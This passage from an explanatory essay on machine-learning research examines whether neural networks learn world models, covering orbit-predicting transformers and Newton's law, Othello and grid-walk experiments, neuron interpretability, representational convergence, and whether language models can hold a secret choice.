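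GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it passed the compression test for only 21 per cent of states. The paper's main text puts every model below 40 per cent, although its results table gives Qwen 1.5, a Chinese open model with 110 billion parameters, a score of 53 per cent. This test was also strict. A model that judged each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would agree with itself on all five sampled statements in only 37 per cent of cases. The scores show inconsistent judgements, but they can't distinguish a model with a faulty picture of the seats from one that makes occasional reasoning mistakes. The models tested were released in 2023 and 2024, so the results are also weak evidence about current models.

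The original tests require a known set of states, a rule for moving between them and a threshold for what counts as possible. Researchers have since relaxed some of these requirements. The chess adversary needs no threshold, because it uses only the network's chosen move, and it works for rules that no finite automaton can express. Laufer and Kleinberg's *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* keeps the automaton but compares probabilities directly, so a probability just below a cut-off no longer counts as completely different from one just above it. The paper measures whether a model's predictions are similar enough after two routes to the same state and different enough after routes to different states.

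*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) makes the comparison inside the network, using transformers that write out intermediate steps. It measures compression as the overlap between the sets of neurons that two prompts activate when they lead to the same state. This could show whether both prompts put the network in the same internal condition, but a low overlap need not affect its answers, since different neurons can do the same job.

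*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) tests ordinary language without a list of states. It treats prompts with the same underlying intent as routes to one state, and compares the full range of responses a model gives to each. The method can cover subjects that nobody could describe with an automaton, but someone still has to decide which prompts are equivalent, and a model that gives the same wrong answers to all of them would pass. A failure is also harder to interpret than a wrong turn in Manhattan. The model might have an incoherent picture of the subject, or it might have sound knowledge of the subject but an organisation that a change of wording can disturb.

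## Does a model that predicts orbits learn the law of gravity?

A network with a transferable world model should learn new tasks through it. Forced detours cannot test this, because the task stays the same. Astronomy has a famous example of a model that did transfer. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law about forces:

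F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the gravitational pull between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In a social media thread, Vafa (2025) noted that Newton's laws added little for people who cared only about orbits, but also explained pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws.

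### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' pull on one another. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, using 20 billion tokens of this data.

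On new solar systems, the network's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is not hard to get for the next observation, because even guessing that a planet stays where it is gives a small error. But the network was also accurate 100 observations ahead, where its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that guess's error.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues call their random-label test of transfer, outlined earlier with the taxi example, an inductive bias probe. Despite the name, it reads nothing from the activations. For a world with a finite set of states, such as Othello boards, it works as follows:

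1. Choose the world model to test, which assigns a state to every input.
2. Label 100 inputs with 0 or 1 at random, always giving inputs in the same state the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples.
4. Record the labels that the copy predicts for other inputs.
5. Repeat the procedure with new random labels, starting from the original network each time, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
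6. Compare the copies' predictions for many pairs of inputs.

The comparison produces two scores. The score for *respecting* states measures how often a copy gives the same label to two inputs in the same state. The score for *distinguishing* states measures how often it gives different labels to two inputs in different states. Different states receive the same random label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores. A learner organised around the true states would score 1, and a score of 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that labelled every input 0 would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any.

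The probe does not measure accuracy, because if none of the 100 examples comes from a given state, either label is a reasonable guess for that state, as long as the network applies it consistently.

Orbits need a different version of the test, because two planets almost never have exactly the same state. The state here consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities, and each artificial task is to predict a weighted sum of these numbers. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The network should make similar predictions for two points whenever the oracle does, but it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

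### Asking for the force

Vafa and colleagues then tested more directly whether the network had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well, so the labels were enough for a learner that knew the true state.

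A larger test used about 10,000 systems with one planet each. After fine-tuning the network to predict the strength of the force, Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass. If the mass is in solar masses, as in the simulation, this formula is nearly constant, because no planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The program found the correct law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

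Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, or "galaxy", which goes further than the evidence. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test systems. If that network's predictions follow no simple formula, the search will probably return a different poor approximation each time. The failure to recover Newton's law is therefore a more reliable finding than the differences between the formulas the search returned.

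The larger test also put the network at a disadvantage because only the oracle received the planets' masses. A planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so its positions do not reveal that mass. The force is proportional to it, however, and the simulated masses varied by a factor of 10,000. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues added two labelled points from every test orbit to the training data, but the network could benefit from them only by remembering the right scale for each of 1,000 orbits.

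Missing masses can't be the whole explanation, though. In the solar system test, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which made the planet's mass irrelevant, and the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion depends on both masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

In a small experiment on general language models, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them, without explaining that these numbers were forces. The models mostly failed to give the remaining forces, although their training text certainly included Newton's law. This result is harder to interpret, because the models may have failed to recognise the numbers as forces rather than failed to apply the law. Newer models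 have since replaced all three.

### States that allow the same next move

Vafa and colleagues used two simpler worlds to investigate what the networks learn instead. The first is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares these to lily pads. A frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and a listener has to work out where it is. The second world is Othello. The table compares transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Each pair of numbers gives the score for respecting states, then the score for distinguishing them.

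| Network | Training before the probe | Five lily pads | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer | Next-token prediction | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| LSTM | None | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| LSTM | Next-token prediction | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

After training, the networks' most probable moves were legal every time on the lily pads and more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello. Their inductive bias was also good with two or three lily pads, but it got worse as the number of pads increased, and the transformer was consistently the weakest of the five kinds of network. In Othello, the transformer trained on games was no better at respecting boards than one with random weights, and it was worse at distinguishing them.

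This is surprising because probes can read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT. The narrow set of boards may be part of the explanation. In ordinary games, two sequences rarely lead to the same board unless one rearranges the other, so a network could score well just by spotting rearrangements. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that all rearrange the same ten moves. The scores therefore describe how networks generalise among similar early positions, not across the whole game. They also depend on how many examples the network receives. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for distinguishing Othello boards rose to 0.85, but its score for respecting them fell to 0.58.

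Networks of all five kinds were more likely to confuse two states if the same moves were legal in both. Among five lily pads, for example, the three in the middle allow the same calls, so a network can predict legal calls there without tracking which of them the frog is on. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. In a related experiment, networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one.

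This fits the theory of training on prediction loss, since a distinction that does not affect the next token lowers the loss only if it helps predict later tokens. But a score of 0.46 is well above zero, so the networks still separated many boards that allowed the same moves.

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three natural questions about the Othello board, such as whether black or white has more discs. The transformer trained on games answered that question correctly 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights. Earlier training on games helped every kind of network on all three questions. Learning to predict moves had therefore taught the networks something reusable about the board, although not enough to generalise well from 100 arbitrary labels.

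### Ellipses instead of forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to choices in its design, beginning with the 7,000 bins. Each bin begins as a random vector, so the network starts with no information about which bins are adjacent. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot calculate an inverse-square force without reliable distances.

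More data can repair the map, but fine bins require a lot of it. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required slightly more than twice the data for an equally good map.

This explanation is incomplete. The probe covered only the network's input vectors, which later layers can combine in other ways. The network predicted positions far more accurately than a map with an R² of 0.86 would allow, so it must have had finer information about position.

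Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with plain numbers for the coordinates. This guarantees that nearby positions have similar inputs, but it also means that when the network continues from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

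Even then, the network did not become Newtonian until they also restricted how far back it could look. The reason is visible in a standard approximation for motion over a short interval Δt:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The terms 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. A Newtonian prediction therefore needs only the two latest positions, whereas a Keplerian prediction fits an ellipse to many past positions and continues along it.

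Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths, then used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length, width and orientation.

| Past positions available | R² for ellipse parameters | R² for force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network with the long context predicted more accurately, although it was the less Newtonian of the two. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to noise, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. In this setting, the geometric solution gives a lower loss, so there is no particular reason to expect more training on the same task to move the network towards the law of gravity.

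The evidence that the short-context network learned Newton's law is narrower than it looks. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the network had to learn only how force varies with distance, not how it depends on mass. The near-perfect R² confirms that the network computes the acceleration, but the approximation above shows that any accurate prediction from two positions requires the acceleration in some form.

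### Is the Keplerian solution a world model?

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a Keplerian network is a world model, because people can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and several different models may suit the same task equally well. The paper on the Keplerian network instead compares it to a curve-fitter that "effectively" memorises its training data, and reserves scientific understanding for models that find the mechanism. Vafa's criterion also excludes a Keplerian network unless it helps with tasks beyond orbits.

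The charge of memorisation seems too harsh. If the star's mass is fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. Kepler's variables and Newton's therefore describe the same state. A network that used Kepler's could still be coherent, treating all histories that lead to the same state alike.

The difference appears when a second star of similar mass is added. The planet no longer follows an ellipse, but Newton's law still applies to each pair of bodies. On Jacob Andreas's scale, the Keplerian network is closer to an orrery than to a gravitational simulator. It models planets orbiting a single star and would probably be of little use for other arrangements of bodies. On Freeborn's account, a system understands particular properties of its target, so a network could understand where planets go without understanding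 the forces on them.

The choice of variables also affects the orbit version of the inductive bias probe. The Othello version depends only on whether two inputs have the same state, so how a network represents the board makes no difference. But the artificial tasks for orbits were weighted sums of Newton's variables, so a network organised around ellipses could hold the same information and still generalise differently from 100 examples. The poor result shows that the network did not favour simple functions of Newton's variables, though the network may still have had an organised model of orbits.

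Liu suggests that more varied training would favour Newton's laws. Chaotic systems don't follow a simple curve that a model could continue, but Newton's laws describe both them and the planets.

### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is supposed to measure?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that the original network did encode the force but that fine-tuning damaged the encoding before anyone measured it. To avoid this, they froze the network's weights and trained a linear probe on its tenth-layer activations. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the original training data and compared it with several other methods.

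| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The control probe on raw positions shows that the network's computation made the force much easier to read than it was in the input. The force was also readable even though this network learned from the 7,000 bins, which counts against a claim in the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* that a network cannot learn any world model without spatial smoothness.

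In our solar system, the fully fine-tuned network's predictions for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the Sun repelled the planet. The frozen probe did well on most planets, but its correlation for Venus was about 0.4 and its average error for Uranus was about 70 per cent.

Internò and colleagues looked for the damage inside the fine-tuned network. Weights in the first five layers changed by less than 2 per cent, while those in the next six changed by about 10 per cent. They also measured how similarly the activations were arranged before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. The early layers stayed close to 1, but the heavily changed ones fell below 0.2. Among the neurons whose weights changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and with its distance from the star each fell by about 0.15. Correlations with mass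 did not fall.

They blame narrow fine-tuning data. The original training covered stars with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, but in their copy of the fine-tuning data every star had the Sun's mass. A network trained on such data can reduce its error with shortcuts that fail on other data, and nothing in the training rewards it for keeping its more general knowledge of motion.

This is a plausible account of the solar system test, where all eight planets orbit the same star. It doesn't explain the larger test, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned that network on about 9,000 systems whose stars had different masses. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step of fine-tuning, also differed. Internò and colleagues used 0.001, five times the 0.0002 that Vafa and colleagues chose for the solar system test after trying rates up to 0.0005. The higher rate alone could have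 caused much of the damage.

"Erasure" also overstates a fall of 0.15 in the best single-neuron correlation. The information may have moved to other neurons or spread across many, and a large change in how the activations are arranged does not show that the information is gone.

Fine-tuning gave more mixed results in experiments on simulated fluids. For a turbulent gas, full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.81 with the gas's internal energy, compared with 0.83 for the frozen probe. For an exploding star, the original networks predicted badly and the best frozen probe reached only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71, evidently because it taught the network something new. Performance after fine-tuning can therefore overstate what a network had already learned, as well as understate it.

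### A readable force may not be a used one

The frozen probe shows that the force can be decoded, at least approximately, but not that the network computes orbits from forces. A correlation of 0.91 means that the probe accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in force. Liu and colleagues got an R² of about 0.9 for force from the network that they classify as Keplerian. The set-ups differ, but this result shows that force can be decoded this accurately from a network that works mainly with ellipses.

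Internò and colleagues derive an upper limit on the frozen probe's error for networks that predict by adding a change to the current state. This limit falls as the networks' predictions improve. The result also suggests that a probe can read a physical quantity from a network because the network predicts well, whatever method it uses to predict.

Symbolic regression on the probe's output did not recover Newton's law either. It gave 0.1/r² plus a sine term, which Internò and colleagues describe as residual noise. But the sine term need not be small. If r is in astronomical units, 0.1/r² is 0.1 at the Earth's distance from the Sun and about 0.004 at Jupiter's, whereas a sine can be as large as 1. Another candidate formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. The inverse-square term is encouraging, but the search did not isolate it cleanly.

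A model's state can be readable even when its rule for how that state changes is wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrate this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planning program the exact state but added noise to the rule it used to predict the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the program's predictions over many steps and its performance both got worse.

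An intervention would be more informative, as it was for Othello-GPT. Researchers could strengthen the force signal in the orbit network's activations and check whether the predicted path bends more sharply towards the star. They could also edit the encoded ellipse parameters and check whether the predicted path follows the new ellipse. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report such an edit.

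Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to either reply, but they addressed part of the second in their original paper. They point out that many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, so a successful probe cannot identify the one the network uses. They studied how networks learn because people adapt foundation models to new tasks.

On that view, damage during fine-tuning is part of the result, not a measurement error. If fine-tuning a network to predict forces stops it from using information it already had about them, that information does not transfer by fine-tuning, though it may transfer by another method. A linear probe trained on the network's frozen activations also learns a new task, and with 10,000 examples it predicted forces fairly accurately for unfamiliar orbits. Whether the orbit network has a transferable model of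 gravity therefore depends partly on how people adapt it.

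## Can equally good predictions come from different internal organisation?

A network can predict an orbit from an ellipse or from a force. But the orbit networks differed in accuracy as well as method, so they do not show whether two networks can predict equally well while organising the same information differently. Experiments with random walks on a grid are a better test, because researchers can calculate the lowest possible loss and check that every network has reached it.

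### Walks that have to end on time

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a walker that starts at the centre of a grid and makes 20 moves, each left, right, up or down. In the basic version, it must finish at the centre, and all walks that do so are equally likely. The walker therefore tends to move back towards the centre, and this tendency is stronger the fewer moves it has left. If it is two squares to the right of the centre with 18 moves left, it goes left with probability 0.31 and right with probability 0.20. From the same square with 14 moves left, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.18.

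A second version has two possible end points, and a third has obstacles. In all three, the walker's position and the number of moves so far determine the probability of every possible future. The experimenters trained small transformers and 60 recurrent networks to predict the next move from the moves alone, at most eight at a time. Both kinds of network reached the lowest possible loss.

The transformers computed the position in one step. Their attention averaged the vectors for all earlier moves, with roughly equal weight on each. "Left" and "right" had opposite vectors, as did "up" and "down", so the average gave the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves. The activations also encoded the number of moves.

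A probe could read these three coordinates (horizontal, vertical and time) from the activations, but that alone would not show how much else the activations contained. The experimenters therefore also predicted the activations from the coordinates. The R² was between 0.86 and 0.99, so at this stage the activations contained little besides the walker's position and the time.

Networks trained on different versions of the walk also had nearly the same representation. The best-trained networks scored 0.95 to 0.97 across versions on linear CKA, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, with 1 for a perfect match. Each transformer layer then passes its vectors through a block of neurons called an MLP. The networks diverged there because each one turned the shared coordinates into the probabilities for its own version. For one pair of versions, similarity fell from 0.82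 before the MLP to 0.43 after it.

The obstacles created three squares from which the walker could go only up or down, with equal probability. Only one was the destination, so the squares differed in the longer sequences of moves that followed. The transformers represented the three squares differently, although predicting the next move did not require it.

Probes could also read position and time from the recurrent networks. But the three coordinates accounted for only part of those networks' activations, which mixed them with other information, and no separate stage held mainly the coordinates. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a recurrent network has to use its running state both to remember the past and to predict the next move, whereas a transformer can do these jobs in different places. Still, it shows that the lowest possible loss does not determine how a network arranges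 what it has learned. The paper did not test the networks outside their training conditions, so it is unknown whether the difference would affect how well they adapt.

### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that differences in internal organisation can matter a great deal. They call a representation **fractured** if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts. A model would have a fractured concept of addition if it used one mechanism to add prices and another to add distances. A representation is **entangled** if behaviours that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind it. They hypothesise that standard training towards a fixed objective tends to produce representations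 with both faults.

Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. The same procedure can turn any neuron's activations into a picture, so a person can look at every step of the computation.

One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the software made the next generation by randomly changing the parents' networks. Nobody had set out to breed a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in a standard layered form, made a copy with random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The copy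 learned to draw a practically identical skull.

The two networks looked very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the picture became symmetric only in the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture, usually breaking its symmetry without producing a recognisable variation. The paper prints examples chosen to show each network at its best, but they also published the full set. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder pictures, and when they moved the weights in random directions instead of one at a time.

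However, the weight test is biased towards the evolved network. Visitors chose among pictures made by randomly changing a network's weights, so a network whose changes produced sensible new pictures was more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent rewarded the copy only for matching one finished picture. The experiment therefore shows that identical behaviour can come from very different internals, but it is weaker evidence that gradient descent caused the difference. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target is a more likely cause than the algorithm. They cite earlier work in which the evolutionary algorithm was given a Picbreeder picture as its target and found networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals.

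### How far does the skull bear on language models?

Kumar and colleagues compare the skull to everything a language model does, since the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. But the copy was trained on the whole picture, so it never had to generalise, and learning that skulls are symmetric would not have helped it. A language model, by contrast, encounters far more sums than it could memorise, and one mechanism for adding might lower its loss more efficiently than hundreds of special cases. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on very many skulls might learn the symmetry, though it might instead become more fractured as its loss falls. They leave that experiment for future work.

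Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three trials out of three. It answered ten every time when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They call this "clear evidence" of fracture, which is too strong, because a model with a single adding mechanism would make the same mistake if it misread a number when the question was about animals.

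GPT-4 gets these sums right, but that doesn't show that its internal organisation is sound either. Better coverage of the training data could hide a fracture in that organisation without repairing it, just as the trained network's perfect skull image hid its disorder. Researchers have to examine the model's internal representations to find out.

### Most neurons seem to have one main job

For years, researchers found the neurons in language models hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described many of them as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

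In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was largely wrong. Cammarata counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

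Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons that start with one concept and expand from it during training. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. This also shows why the 90 per cent figure is rough, since it depends on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what someone regards as a single job.

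The essay drew praise and strong objections. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' internal workings. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, since someone could know what most of the parts do without knowing how they work together.

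More systematic experiments support part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still make the same contribution when the subjects are unrelated. For example, one neuron in a Llama 3.1 model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

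A model may also need only a small share of its neurons for any one prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

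*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear function, tracing a single prediction through the largest model means tracking hundreds of thousands of them.

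### Does one job per neuron rule out fracture?

A model can be fractured even if each of its neurons has a single clear job, because polysemanticity and fracture are different faults. A polysemantic neuron serves several concepts, whereas fracture means that several disconnected mechanisms serve the same concept. Suppose a model used one group of neurons to add pencils and another to add chickens. Its ability to add would be fractured even if every neuron in both groups had only one job. Othello-GPT is a similar, real case. Many of its neurons follow short, readable rules, yet it seems to work out the board from a collection of local rules.

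A small image model might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. This finding, which Cammarata offers as reassuring, could even be a sign of fracture. The split is harmless if the specialised neurons share what the network has learned about cars in general. But if each group of neurons has its own copy of that knowledge, what the network learns about one kind of car may not carry over to the others.

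The most relevant evidence, from Shone and Dunlap, is ambiguous. They found that a model recalls a fact through several readable paths, and that making it get the fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Having several paths that all contribute to one answer may just make recall more reliable. Recall would be fractured if the model used different paths for the same fact in different contexts, and correcting one path left the others unchanged. Researchers could test for fracture by finding the neurons a model needs for addition problems about pencils, switching them off, and checking whether it can still solve addition problems about chickens.

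Neurons that each have one job count against one form of entanglement, in which unrelated behaviours share a neuron. But these neurons could still interfere with each other through their connections. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, discuss connections that link interpretable components but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These can arise because all the components read from and write to a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them completely separate.

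### Do capable models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike internally as they improve, converging on a shared statistical model of reality whether they learn from text or images. They had found that the better a language model was, the more its activations for captions resembled a vision model's activations for the matching pictures. If they are right, the grid networks and the skulls may be poor guides to large models, which train on much more varied data and are more likely to reach the same solution.

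*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the trend came from the way researchers measured it. When the number of pictures is limited, measures such as CKA give even unrelated activations a similarity score above zero, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A deeper model provides more pairs to compare, so its best match tends to be higher by chance alone. Better models are often wider and deeper, so both effects can look like convergence.

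To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled each score:

s′ = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Here s is the original score, and τ is a high score for shuffled pairs, such as one that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed. If s is below τ, the corrected score is zero. If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. Garg's correction for the information contained in place names has the same form.

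They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 pictures with text. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The remaining correlation is much weaker but does not rule out some convergence.

A different measure takes the ten pictures most similar to each picture according to the vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to the language model, then counts how many match. Chance would produce about 1 per cent agreement. This measure's correlation with language model ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Better language models therefore matched vision models more closely on which things are most alike, but not on how far apart those things are. The language models came from families first released in 2022 and 2023, so the result may not hold for current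 ones.

Researchers still dispute what models converge on. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone probably cannot explain the similarity, because activations also depend on the inputs chosen for the comparison. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the rival hypotheses may reflect different ways of looking at the same models, and proposes describing what two models share by listing every similarity criterion they meet.

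Even strong agreement on such a measure would leave much about a network's organisation unknown. A comparison that reports the best-matching layers would have given the two grid networks a score of at least 0.82, although their similarity after the MLP was only 0.43. These measures also compare activations on a chosen set of inputs, without changing any weights. Two models could closely match in which pictures they represent as similar, even if each uses one mechanism to add pencils and another to add chickens.

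## What does a language model keep when it is interrupted or its context changes?

Different networks can make the same predictions from different internal states, but in a single model with fixed weights, the text so far determines the activations. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that randomness occurs only when software picks the next token, which then becomes part of the text.

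A pause alone does not harm an ordinary transformer. If someone stops it mid-sentence and gives the same text to another copy a week later, the copy will continue from the same state, apart from small rounding differences between computers. As Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, the activations that services store to save computing time hold nothing that the model could not recompute from the text. However, the model loses any choice that left no trace in the text.

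### Thinking of a number

A chatbot asked to think of a number will usually reply that it has done so. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss the same situation in twenty questions, a game where one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. They argue that the model never settles on an object. Each answer rules out some possibilities, and the object named at the end is "generated on the fly", so regenerating the final reply may produce a different object that also fits the answers.

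Shkolnikov tested this with two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov listed ten options in the prompt and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. In a second version, the prompt included the secret choice, number 8. The models then gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, so they can evidently retain a choice that is written in their context.

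Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that an agent limited to the public conversation cannot answer consistently with a fixed secret while the conversation leaves that secret undetermined. Suppose two secrets fit the conversation so far but require different answers to the next question. The agent sees the same text in both cases, so its answer probabilities are the same and cannot be right for both secrets.

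This proof assumes that the secret could have been different while the text stayed the same, as when a person picks at random. It does not rule out a model whose secret is 7 in every such conversation. Such a model could answer consistently without storing anything, because its weights and the prompt would determine the number.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was 1. In separate conversations, they asked about each of the other numbers, with 200 trials per number. If a model settles on one number in each conversation, whether the same one every time or a random one, its rates of answering "yes" to the ten questions should add up to 1.

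Seven models never said "yes" to any number, and the total for another four was close to zero. "No" is a good guess each time, since any particular number is probably wrong, but a model that always says "no" has ruled out every number. For one version of GPT-4o, the total depended on the range of numbers. Its total of 1.085, with most "yes" answers going to 7, resembled a nearly fixed choice, but the total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

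### Does a hidden choice drift, or was there none?

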